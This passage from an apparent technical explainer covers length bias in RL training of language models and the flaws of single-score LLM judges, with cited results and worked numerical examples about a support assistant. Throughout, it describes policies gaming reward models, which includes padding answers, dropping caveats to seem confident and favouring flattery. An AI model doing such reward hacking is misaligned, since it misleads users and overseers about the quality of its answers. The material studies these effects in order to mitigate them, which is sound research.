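where N is the number of responses and σ is the standard deviation of their rewards. A positive value means that the update favours longer responses. Han and colleagues infer that a policy cannot exploit length under GRPO, since writing more pays only if longer answers are more often right.

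Their derivation assumes that every response finishes before the token limit. More importantly, it assumes a loss that averages over all the tokens in the group together, as in DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Every token then has the same weight for a given advantage. The bias that Liu and colleagues describe comes from GRPO's original averaging rule, which DAPO replaced.

Suppose we apply the same count to a group with two correct answers of 400 tokens each and two wrong ones of 100 and 1,000 tokens. The correct answers are shorter on average (400 against 550). Averaging over all tokens gives a net pressure proportional to 400 + 400 − 100 − 1,000 = −300, so the policy should write less. If each response's contribution is first divided by its length, the same rewards give 0.995 + 0.995 − 0.980 − 0.998 = +0.012, so the policy should write more. The division gives extra weight to the short wrong answer,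 so the update discourages stopping after 100 tokens much more strongly than stopping after 1,000.

The count is crude, because at most positions the policy has almost no chance of stopping, so a change in the continuing tokens hardly affects length. It also shows only that GRPO reinforces any link between length and correctness in its samples. If correct answers are longer because they end with a summary, the update will reinforce the summary.

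In practice, wrong answers are often longer than correct ones. Fatemi and colleagues report that one reasoning model used an average of 3,518 tokens for correct answers to a set of mathematics problems and 11,519 for wrong ones. Hard problems may both take longer and go wrong more often, so we can't conclude from these figures that training caused the gap. But when wrong answers are longer, Han and colleagues' formula predicts shorter responses. Fatemi and colleagues found that length fell as accuracy rose, under both PPO and GRPO, when they trained on problems that the model could sometimes solve.

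Other results also suggest that wrong answers contribute to longer outputs. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and wrong responses than when it used only correct ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with per-response averaging, its wrong answers tended to be longer than its correct ones. But averaging may have only a modest effect in ordinary GRPO. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* describes the effect as not very significant there, because correct and wrong responses roughly balance, but stronger in GSPO, a variant that computes probability ratios for whole sequences.

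### No averaging rule is neutral

Replacing the division has side effects. Shen and colleagues note that Dr. GRPO reduces the length bias but makes updates noisier. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a different bias that comes from averaging over all tokens. If wrong responses are on average three times as long as correct ones, they contribute three times as much to the loss, and training mostly suppresses mistakes.

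Huang and colleagues trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems with each rule. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose responses varied more in length, averaging over all tokens reached a higher peak accuracy but often lost more of it by the end of training. Averaging per response was generally steadier with Qwen3-1.7B, whose wrong answers were much longer than its correct ones. Huang and colleagues propose a compromise that averages over tokens separately for responses with positive advantages and those with negative advantages, then weights the two averages by the number of responses in each group. On one dataset, Qwen3-1.7B finished with 47.0% accuracy under this compromise, compared with 44.8% under per-response averaging and 43.6% under averaging over all tokens. In other runs, one of the older rules did better. The best choice seems to depend on how the lengths of correct and wrong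 answers are distributed, which a team can measure before training.

### When the longer answer is better

Some of the preference for length is justified. A customer whose router drops its connection may need six steps, and an answer that stops after the third is worse because it is shorter. *Judging the Judges* included pairs in which one answer was a truncated version of the other. All the judges, including those that had marked down filler, preferred the complete answer, with accuracies between 88% and 100%.

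*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews research that divides an answer's success with LLM judges into its desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and the amount of information it contains. Longer answers won mainly because they contained more information. More information is a reasonable ground for preferring an answer, but the researchers measured it by entropy, which is high when text is hard to predict, so irrelevant or false details can count as information too. The review also mentions evidence that GPT-4 judges preferred long answers even when the answers were wrong.

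Length can also help a model to get the answer right. In one of Singhal and colleagues' examples, a model was asked which mixture a magnet would separate. Before PPO, it chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then went on to discuss glass, cups, sand and salt. A reward for the whole response reinforces the valuable correction along with the discussion, most of which was not valuable. In mathematical reasoning, Fatemi and colleagues suggest that writing more helps while the risk of a dead end is low, but harms accuracy once the model is likely to repeat itself or follow a false approach. They also cite findings that each problem needs some minimum number of tokens, below which performance drops sharply.

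The value of a longer answer therefore depends on the question, and an average over questions hides this. Suppose half of a company's prompts ask for instructions, and raters prefer the longer answer to these 76% of the time. The other half ask for a single fact, such as an opening time, and raters prefer the longer answer to these only 36% of the time. Overall, they prefer the longer answer 56% of the time. A reward model that has learned about length but cannot distinguish the two kinds of question will score the longer answer slightly higher on both. Training will teach the policy to add paragraphs to an opening time, even though most raters prefer the shorter answer. Subtracting a fixed amount for length would correct those answers but make the instructions too short.

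## Limiting length without creating a new problem

The easiest fix for the support company is to delete the reward of 0.01 per word, but this would not remove any preference the judge has for length or any division by response length in the software.

It is hard to predict how much growth this leaves, even with a known reward model. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) and *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) both report GRPO runs with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and no length term. In the first, the average answer of Qwen3-8B on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. In the second, answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct grew only from 192 to 204 tokens. Lamparth and colleagues used a much stronger KL penalty (β = 0.02 instead of 0.001) and a limit of 256 tokens instead of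 4,096, so their policy had much less room to exploit the reward model.

Growth in response length can hide a loss of quality. After training with plain GRPO, the smaller Qwen3-4B's score on Arena-Hard-Auto rose from 66.6 to 85.8, but its win rate on AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, fell from 40.1% to 33.9%.

### Target lengths and penalties

If deletion isn't enough, the designer can state what length is acceptable. A target band costs nothing inside the range and charges for the distance outside it:

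length term = −λ × (number of tokens below the lower edge or above the upper edge)

Under GRPO, it matters that the length penalty is zero across a range of lengths rather than only at a single target. Suppose four equally good answers have 80, 100, 120 and 140 tokens. If the target is 110 tokens and the penalty is λ per token away from it, the advantages are −1, +1, +1 and −1 for any positive λ, so the policy learns to hit 110 exactly. If lengths from 80 to 150 tokens have no penalty, all four advantages are zero.

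A band works when the designer knows the right length in advance, as with a text message or a one-line summary. Support questions vary too much for that. A band from 10 to 300 words would fit both an opening time and a six-step repair, but it would also allow 290 words of padding around the opening time. Using a separate band for each type of question would require a reliable way to classify questions. A band also rewards each added token below its lower edge, so a 60-word answer that falls short of the minimum can earn reward by adding filler.

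A penalty per token needs no target:

reward = quality reward − α × number of tokens

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this penalty with PPO and a simpler algorithm, ReMax. To cancel a reward model's length bias exactly, α would have to follow the covariance between reward and length, which changes with the policy, so they tuned α as a constant. The penalty improved the win score attainable at a given length, though less than their own method (described below). Singhal and colleagues' version had stopped all progress on two of three datasets.

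Li and colleagues found that an additive length penalty under GRPO failed at every strength they tried. Responses shortened quickly and the task reward deteriorated. The penalty creates a second way to earn reward that doesn't depend on solving the task. If all four answers above are wrong, they tie on task reward, so the shortest gets the largest advantage, just as the longest did under the length bonus. The policy therefore learns to stop early on its hardest prompts.

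The GRPO variant DAPO has a narrower penalty called overlong shaping. It leaves ordinary answers alone and charges only near the limit. For a limit T and a buffer of C tokens, the length term is

0 if length ≤ T − C

−(length − (T − C)) / C if T − C < length ≤ T

−1 if length > T

With T = 400 and C = 100, a 300-token answer loses nothing, a 350-token answer loses 0.5 and a 400-token answer loses 1. The ramp discourages answers from reaching the limit, but it doesn't penalize a needlessly long 280-token reply to a question about opening times. It also can't restart a run that has already stalled with every response at the limit.

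Any fixed threshold also affects hard prompts more than easy ones. Li and colleagues trained a small reasoning model with a hard cut-off instead of DAPO's ramp. With a cut-off of about 4,000 tokens, the model scored 86.5% on the easier mathematics problems of MATH500, close to the 87.2% reached with plain GRPO. On the competition problems of AIME 2024, it scored 32.5%, compared with 41.0% for plain GRPO. Raising the cut-off to about 8,000 tokens improved AIME accuracy by only 2.3 points.

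### Rescaling the reward by relative length

Li and colleagues' own method, GR3 (Group Relative Reward Rescaling), multiplies the reward instead of subtracting from it:

new reward = reward × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

A wrong answer with a reward of 0 stays at 0 however short it is, so length makes no difference in a group where every answer fails. The better an answer is, the more it gains from being concise. Here is a group with an average length of 150 tokens and α = 0.33.

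| Reward | Tokens | Factor | New reward | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 0.60 | 0.54 | +0.90 | +0.45 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.82 | 0.74 | +0.90 | +1.27 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.38 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.09 | −1.51 | −1.46 |

The concise good answer now gets a much larger advantage than the long one, but the long one still scores higher than the mediocre answer half its length. The bad answer gains almost nothing from being the shortest. The reward compares each answer's length with the group's average, so it allows longer answers to prompts that need them.

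The formula assumes that rewards are never negative, but many reward models return negative scores. If two answers both score −2, multiplying by 0.60 gives the longer one −1.2 and multiplying by 0.82 gives the shorter one −1.64, so the longer answer would win. In their chat experiments, Li and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the score of a reference answer and passing the result through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

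Li and colleagues choose α in a short calibration phase. They take the largest value at which an answer with the group's top reward and average length would still have a non-negative advantage in nearly every group (99.9%, for example). No value can prevent negative advantages for every good answer, because when all the answers in a group earn the top reward, only length distinguishes them, and even a tiny α can give the longer ones negative advantages. Li and colleagues discard such groups, but the same thing can still happen to the longer correct answers when 15 out of 16 are correct.

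The results are good, especially for chat.

| Qwen3-8B | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Plain GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Most of the rise from 77.2 to 92.8 comes from reinforcement learning, since plain GRPO reached 90.6. GR3's contribution was to achieve the rise without longer answers. The Arena-Hard-Auto score is not corrected for length, but a judge biased towards long answers would have favoured plain GRPO. Li and colleagues give no margins of error, so GR3's 2.2-point lead over plain GRPO is less certain than the difference in length. In mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GR3 scored 60.1% on AIME 2024 with an average of 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens under plain GRPO. On programming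 tasks, the same model scored slightly lower than with plain GRPO (41.6 against 42.4 on LiveCodeBench) but used 31% fewer tokens.

The value of α does not transfer between tasks. Li and colleagues used 0.33 for mathematics and code but 0.00133 for chat, where an answer of twice the average length loses only 0.13% more of its reward than an average one. Such a small α can probably work because the sigmoid compresses rewards towards 1 once most answers beat the reference, and GRPO then magnifies the remaining differences. That would be consistent with the chat runs, in which answers first grew longer and later became shorter.

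### Taking length out of the reward model

These remedies counteract a length bias without removing it. A team that trains its own reward model can try to remove the bias there.

ODIN gives the reward model two outputs, or heads, for quality and length. During training, the sum of the two has to predict which answer people preferred, under the usual Bradley-Terry loss. A second loss is

|correlation of quality head with length| − correlation of length head with length

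Minimising this loss pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards zero and the length head's towards one. The team then discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality head alone. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, these policies scored higher at a given length than those trained with an ordinary reward model, under both PPO and ReMax. Later attempts to reproduce this benefit were less successful. According to Lamparth and colleagues, one team found that an ODIN policy won 28% of comparisons with the unmitigated policy and lost 31%, though its answers were also shorter (206 tokens against 261). The same team got better results by keeping the length head and letting the prompt determine its weight, which suits questions that differ in how much detail they need.

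A correlation of zero rules out only a straight-line relationship. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. The predicted score rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A constant penalty per token that cancels the bias in short answers would therefore penalize long ones too much.

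Their method, FiMi-RM, first trains an ordinary reward model without correcting its length bias, then fits the curve to that model's scores. After that, it alternates between training the two networks, switching every eight steps. The reward model learns to predict preferences while reducing its correlation with the fitted curve, and the small network fits the curve again. The table shows how often reward models based on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with human choices.

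| Reward model | All pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| With a length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

The overall accuracies are within a point of each other despite a large change in behaviour. When each reward model chose the best of eight answers, FiMi-RM's choices had a length-corrected win rate of 72.6%, against 71.4% for ODIN and 68.3% for the ordinary model. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often want more detail, in which case the ideal correlation with length is not zero.

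Post-hoc calibration, which Zeyu Huang and others proposed, leaves the reward model unchanged. It fits a smooth curve of reward against length over many scored responses, then subtracts the curve's value from each score. Because it needs only scores and lengths, it would also work with an LLM judge. Lamparth and colleagues tested it on five reward models, each choosing among 64 answers per prompt. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all the responses, but rose from 0.103 to 0.116 within each prompt. For one reward model it went from +0.088 to −0.228, so a mild preference for long answers became a stronger preference for short ones.

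Subtracting a length trend from the scores can create a bias against longer answers. Suppose two answers to a question about opening times have 20 and 40 tokens and both score 1, while two answers to a request for a repair guide have 200 and 220 tokens and both score 3. Within each pair, the score doesn't depend on length. But a straight line fitted to all four points rises by about 0.011 per token, and subtracting it lowers the longer answer in each pair by 0.22 relative to the shorter one. GRPO compares answers only within a prompt, so it would train the policy to favor shorter answers. A designer who calibrates scores should therefore measure the correlation between length and score within prompts.

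A team can also address the problem in the training data by using counterfactual pairs. It changes one attribute of an answer, keeps the rest as similar as possible, and labels which version should win. The support company could pair a complete repair guide first with a padded copy, then with a copy missing the last two steps, and mark the original as better both times. The second pair stops the reward model from learning that shorter is always better. Lamparth and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model with counterfactual pairs and raised the policy's length-corrected win rate from 19.0% to 37.2%, while its answers got shorter. The result comes from one small model. Kim and colleagues tested the reward model only on pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, so the test couldn't have shown whether the model had started to favor short answers too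 much.

### Shorter, more confident and more often wrong

A remedy can reduce length as intended and still make the model worse. Lamparth and colleagues call one form of this problem "reward bias substitution". The policy can no longer earn reward through length, so training pushes it towards other features that the reward model overvalues.

They demonstrated it with a plain penalty per token:

reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

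They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, with four random seeds for each of λ = 0, 4 and 8. They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and on TriviaQA, where the model writes an answer to a factual question and gives the likelihood that the answer is right.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
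| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so at 0.5 confidence would not help tell correct answers from wrong ones. At λ = 8, the changes in length, TriviaQA accuracy and all three confidence measures were statistically significant. At λ = 4, only the change in length was clearly significant. A test showed no consistent change in how readily the model abandons its answer when a user objects.

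Accuracy and confidence stayed about the same in the runs without the penalty (λ = 0), so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that it did so by discouraging hedging. Expressions of doubt take up tokens, and other researchers have found that reward models score confident answers above hedged ones, so a policy that drops its caveats reduces its length penalty and gets a higher score from the reward model.

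The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Stated confidence rose by 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the growing gap came from lower accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward came to depend more on confidence, or whether the model refused more questions. The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and with four seeds the 41% estimate has a wide range, from 29% to 52%. The penalty would still have seemed successful to a team that checked only length and MMLU.

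### Why a fixed set of test responses cannot settle the matter

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, checking whether it ranks them well and no longer favours the long ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can reliably show whether the correction removed the bias or only moved it, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response.

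The proof uses a simple case in which each response has three numerical features: length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds all three, though only quality matters, and the remedy removes length from the sum. The features are uncorrelated in the fixed collection, so the corrected reward is uncorrelated with length there. But the features may be correlated in the starting policy's own responses.

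Suppose that the policy's features follow a normal distribution with variances of 1, and that training reaches the optimum under a KL penalty. Multiplying the old probabilities by exp(reward / β) then shifts the average of each feature. Removing length from the reward changes the final averages by

change in confidence = −(correlation of length with confidence) / β

change in quality = −(correlation of length with quality) / β

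With β = 1, four starting policies could give these results. A negative correlation between length and confidence means that the policy's hedged answers tend to be longer.

| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better, but more confident |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias moved to confidence |
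| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The rows differ only in the starting policy. They share a reward model, remedy and set of test responses, so their test scores are identical. Adding more responses to the fixed collection or measuring more features in it would not help, because it would not show how the policy's own answers change under training. To find that out, a developer has to optimise against the corrected reward, at least by picking the best of many samples, and compare the results with those from the uncorrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two starting models and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as well as correctness.

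Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on mitigating reward biases, and none reported enough to show that a remedy had removed a bias rather than shifted it to another feature. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only in Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough of the other features that might have changed. The remaining 13 did not isolate the remedy's effect on the policy's quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in the trained policy's answers. This is a demanding standard, and a remedy may have worked even if the published work did not meet it. GR3's published results also omit confidence, covering only task scores and length.

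### When answers become too short

Overcorrection can be severe even when a penalty spares wrong answers. Li and colleagues tested an earlier method that reduced the reward of correct answers according to

(length − group's mean length) / group's standard deviation of length

On easy questions a trained policy writes answers of nearly equal length, so the standard deviation is small and a few extra tokens bring a large penalty. The same extra tokens are penalized little on hard questions, where lengths vary widely. The method therefore shortened reasoning most where it was already short. At the stronger of two settings, accuracy on MATH500 was 60.5% with 1,265 tokens, compared with 87.2% and 5,788 tokens for plain GRPO, while accuracy on AIME 2024 did not fall. When asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, the model wrote a single line of garbled working and answered −2i instead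 of −2 + 7i.

GR3 avoids this fault by dividing by the mean length, which doesn't approach zero when answers become uniform in length. It can still shorten answers too much. With α = 1, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers on MATH500 fell from 5,399 tokens to 848, and its accuracy fell from 83.9% before training to 83.0%. With α = 0.33, accuracy rose to 89.3%.

Balancing the preference data by length can also make answers too short. In one experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, the policy's answers shrank from 198 tokens before reinforcement learning to 125 after it. A GPT-4o judge preferred these shorter answers in 25% of comparisons and those from the policy trained without mitigation in 45%.

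### Choosing for the support assistant

The company should remove the length bonus and run a short training test before adding anything to replace it. If answers are still too brief, the judge can check for missing steps. A penalty for answers that get close to the token limit is a reasonable safeguard from the start, provided the limit leaves room for the longest genuine repair guide.

If answers then grow without solving more problems, the company can look for the cause by first giving its judge pairs of padded and unpadded answers. If the padded ones win, it can change the instructions or the judge. ODIN and FiMi-RM would require it to train a reward model first, because it uses a prompted judge. If the judge passes the test, the company should check whether its software divides the loss by response length.

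Relative rescaling is the best-supported option if growth continues, but the company cannot copy α = 0.33 from the mathematics experiments. Without the word bonus, a correct, well-formatted answer that the judge scores at 7 has a reward of 9, and a wrong answer with the same judge score has 8. If the correct answer is twice the average length and the wrong one is average, rescaling with α = 0.33 reduces these rewards to 5.4 and 6.0, so the wrong answer gets the higher reward. In this case, the correct answer keeps the higher reward only if α is below 1/7 (about 0.14).

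Target bands make sense only for question types whose answers have a known length, such as questions about opening times, and a plain penalty per token should be the last option. The company should compare answers from policies trained with and without the length control it chooses, separately for short factual questions and long repairs. If accuracy falls, or uncertain answers lose their caveats, the company should weaken the length control before adding another term to compensate.

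## Why one score fails for subjective quality

With the word bonus gone, the judge's overall score dominates the support company's reward, because it can vary by nine points while correctness and format can each add at most one. The judge's instruction, "rate this answer from 1 to 10", is easy to write but causes four problems: answers with different faults can get the same score, the scale is coarse and noisy, users disagree about what a good answer is, and the judge's own preferences become part of the reward.

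### Different faults, same number

Suppose the judge gives two answers to the router question a 6 each. One is friendly but leaves out the step that saves the new setting, so the fix disappears at the next restart. The other contains every step but is curt. Adding the missing step to the first answer would raise its score to 7, and so would adding a friendly opening to the second. Both improvements increase the reward equally, although the company cares far more about the missing step.

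Training then favours whichever improvement the policy already produces more often. Suppose 20% of the starting policy's answers have a friendly opening, 1% include the step, and the KL penalty has strength β = 0.5. If the two features occur independently and each adds one point, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of each by exp(1 / 0.5), or about 7.4. Friendly openings rise from 20% to 65% of answers, while the step rises only from 1% to 7%. The average score rises by about half a point, and almost nine-tenths of that gain comes from friendly openings.

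*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar problem in creative writing, where a text should be well written and follow instructions such as a word limit. In its opening example, an advertising slogan must start with "X" and use at most 15 words. A writing reward model gives 8.9 to a slogan that follows these rules and 9.0 to one that breaks them. If these two slogans made up a GRPO group, the rule-breaking one would get an advantage of +1 and the other −1.

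The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B with several rewards. They trained their writing reward model on 200,000 pairs of texts, in which people had chosen the better one based on quality, adherence, style and experience. A separate model checked the constraints and passed a text only if it met all of them. In the table, WritingBench measures writing quality, and the other two benchmarks measure how well the model follows instructions.

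| Reward | WritingBench | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.14 | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Constraint check only | 5.73 | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR without resampling | 7.34 | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.0% | 86.7% |

Training on the writing score alone improved the writing but made the model worse at following instructions, even though the human choices behind the score were based partly on how well responses followed instructions. Responses also grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average, which makes a word limit hard to meet. (Liao and colleagues' text gives the WritingBench score for this run as 6.35 instead of 7.05, but either figure is an improvement.) Training on the constraint check alone made the writing worse.

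RLMR keeps the two signals separate until it has a whole group of responses. It then subtracts a penalty from every response that breaks a constraint, just large enough to put the best of them a chosen margin below the group's mean:

penalty = (n × highest score among violators + n × margin − sum of all scores) / (n − number of violators)

where n is the size of the group. For the two slogans and a margin of 1, the penalty is (18 + 2 − 17.9) / 1 = 2.1. The rule-breaking slogan drops to 6.9, the mean becomes 7.9, and the two advantages change places.

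The full method also replaces groups with no useful contrast, so the version without this resampling is probably the fairer comparison with simple averaging. That version scores only slightly higher on writing than averaging does (7.34 against 7.13), and a language model assigned the scores. In human comparisons on 200 prompts, evaluators preferred RLMR to the writing-only model in 45.5% of cases and to the averaging model in 33.5%, with the rest ties or losses. These results support measuring constraints separately more strongly than they support RLMR's way of combining them with writing quality.

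### A single point can be noise

Suppose the judge scores four answers 7, 7, 8 and 7. GRPO turns these scores into advantages of −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 and −0.58, the same as for a group with one correct answer and three wrong ones. If the 8 was an accident, noise in the judge's scores updates the policy as strongly as a real difference in correctness would.

Such accidents can be common. If four answers are equally good and the judge gives each an 8 with 10% probability and a 7 otherwise, 34% of groups will contain both scores. With 16 answers per group, 81% will. Whole-number scores also hide real differences. A judge that rounds to the nearest point gives a 7 to answers worth 6.6 and 7.4, so the policy learns nothing from that difference. The same judge gives answers worth 7.4 and 7.6 a 7 and an 8, which turns a smaller difference into a full point.

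Random errors make training less efficient but mostly cancel out over many prompts, whereas a slight, consistent preference does not. Suppose the judge gives an 8 to 12% of flattering answers and 8% of plain ones, and a 7 to the rest. Flattery then raises the average score by only 0.04 points. But in a group of two flattering and two plain answers with exactly one 8, the 8 goes to a flattering answer 61% of the time, and that answer receives the full advantage of 1.73. Averaging several of the judge's scores for each answer would reduce the random errors but not this preference.

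### When users want different answers

Even a judge that perfectly predicted the average user's rating could mislead the company. Suppose 60% of customers like long explanations and 40% want a one-line instruction.

| Answer | Rating by the 60% | Rating by the 40% | Average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 10 | 0 | 6 | +1.22 |
| Medium | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Terse | 0 | 10 | 4 | −1.22 |

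If every customer rated the answers 10, 5 and 0, the advantages would be the same. GRPO therefore pushes the policy towards long answers as strongly as if nobody objected, and 40% of customers get answers they rate 0.

The long answer has the highest average, so a company that cares only about the average should choose it. Another company might prefer the medium answer, which nobody rates below 5. A company could also let customers say how much detail they want, and then every customer could get an answer they rate 10. A company that saw only the average of 6 wouldn't know it had these alternatives.

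Real preferences seem to be divided in much this way. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, analysed 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. They selected English conversations on creative or everyday subjects that didn't require technical accuracy, and excluded those where the voter called both answers bad. Voters chose a winner in 78.8% of cases. Yet when two annotators reviewed 50 of the pairs, they found both answers acceptable in about 92% of them. Excluding pairs that voters called bad raised this figure, but most of these votes still seem to express a preference between two decent answers.

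The researchers also asked GPT-4o to suggest criteria that would favour each answer in a pair, then used an algorithm to sort the criteria into two clusters by meaning. The clusters barely matched the split between criteria that favoured winners and those that favoured losers (the agreement score was 0.001, where 0 is chance). For example, some voters chose detail and others chose brevity. The test is crude because the two clusters could easily form around some other difference, such as subject matter.

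Jia and colleagues tested seven reward models whose accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark mainly about correctness, ranged from 59.0% to 84.1%. On the LMArena votes, all seven scored between 60.0% and 68.7%. Two models that were 12.8 points apart on RewardBench 2 scored 62.1% and 62.3% on the votes. Jia and colleagues note that human annotators agree with one another only about 70% to 80% of the time, which limits the accuracy of any reward model that must give every voter the same verdict.

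They then built a reward model that takes a stated preference as an extra input and used it to rank 12 language models. Under a standard reward model, DeepSeek-R1 ranked first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked last, but they swapped places when the stated preference was for concise answers.

### Comparisons do not show how much people care

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Its hypothetical example is an assistant that helps students apply to American colleges and learns from its users' feedback. Most of the users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which slightly benefits the majority but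 seriously harms students who need the money.

A rating could at least record that the grant matters enormously to some users. A comparison records only which answer someone preferred. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory:

Borda count of a response = average probability that people prefer it to another response

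In the example of the three answers, the long one beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. The medium answer has 0.5 and the terse one 0.4, the same order as the average ratings. Suppose instead that the majority likes all three answers and rates them 10, 9 and 8, while the minority still rates them 0, 5 and 10. The averages become 6, 7.4 and 8.8, so the terse answer is now best. But no customer has changed the order of their preferences, so the comparisons and Borda counts stay the same, and the reward model still ranks the long answer first.

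A better algorithm can't fix this, because the two groups of customers produce identical data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the order of average ratings from comparisons alone. They also show that the order learned from comparisons matches the order of average ratings if, roughly, hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response's rating. Ignoring the strength of preferences can be an advantage, because a few people with extreme views can decide the result of an average.

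Hidden context can also come from the annotation instructions. In a widely used dataset from Anthropic, annotators judged half of the pairs on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to elicit harmful content. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response above a safe one for 52.4% of the jailbreaks, and the harmlessness model did so for 3.7%. But the harmlessness model recognised helpful answers to ordinary questions only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model. The combined model recognised them 68.2% of the time and favoured the harmful response for 25.1% of the jailbreaks, a balance between helpfulness and safety that nobody had chosen.

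### The judge's own preferences

A judge asked for an overall score has to decide what quality means. More specific instructions help, but they don't entirely replace the judge's own preferences. Jia and colleagues gave judges criteria that GPT-4o had written and asked which answer satisfied them better. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 95.7% of the time when the criteria favoured the answer that the voter had preferred, but 89.3% when they favoured the other one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 95.1% and 83.3%. Jia and colleagues conclude that the judges had learned the crowd's general preferences and sometimes applied them instead of the stated criteria. A small model that they trained to follow criteria had no such gap (97.0% and 97.5%). These accuracies are probably higher than a company could expect from its own instructions, because GPT-4o had read both answers before writing the criteria.

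A judge may also be good at finding mistakes but poor at assessing the quality of texts without them. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called WritingPreferenceBench. Twenty language models wrote stories, poems, speeches and other texts, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of the texts for grammatical, factual or similar faults. Trained annotators scored the rest for creative quality from 0 to 3. The benchmark contains 1,800 pairs of texts in which at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point.

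The researchers tested three kinds of evaluator: classifiers, which score a text directly; generative reward models, which write out their reasoning first; and LLM judges. The table gives the average accuracy for each kind, with the range across models in brackets. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Evaluator | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Four classifiers | 52.3% (46.8–62.6) | 53.1% (51.2–55.6) |
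| Three generative reward models | 67.0% (56.8–81.8) | 62.1% (50.3–73.3) |
| Fourteen LLM judges | 55.5% (46.4–68.7) | 52.0% (42.0–62.7) |

Ying and colleagues contrast the classifiers' results with the 95% that reward models reach on the original RewardBench, where many of the worse answers contain objective faults. Some judges did worse than guessing, including OpenAI's o3, which agreed with the annotators on only 42.0% of the Chinese pairs. A policy trained on o3's choices would tend to move away from what the annotators liked. Newer judges may be better, but a company would need to run a similar test to know.

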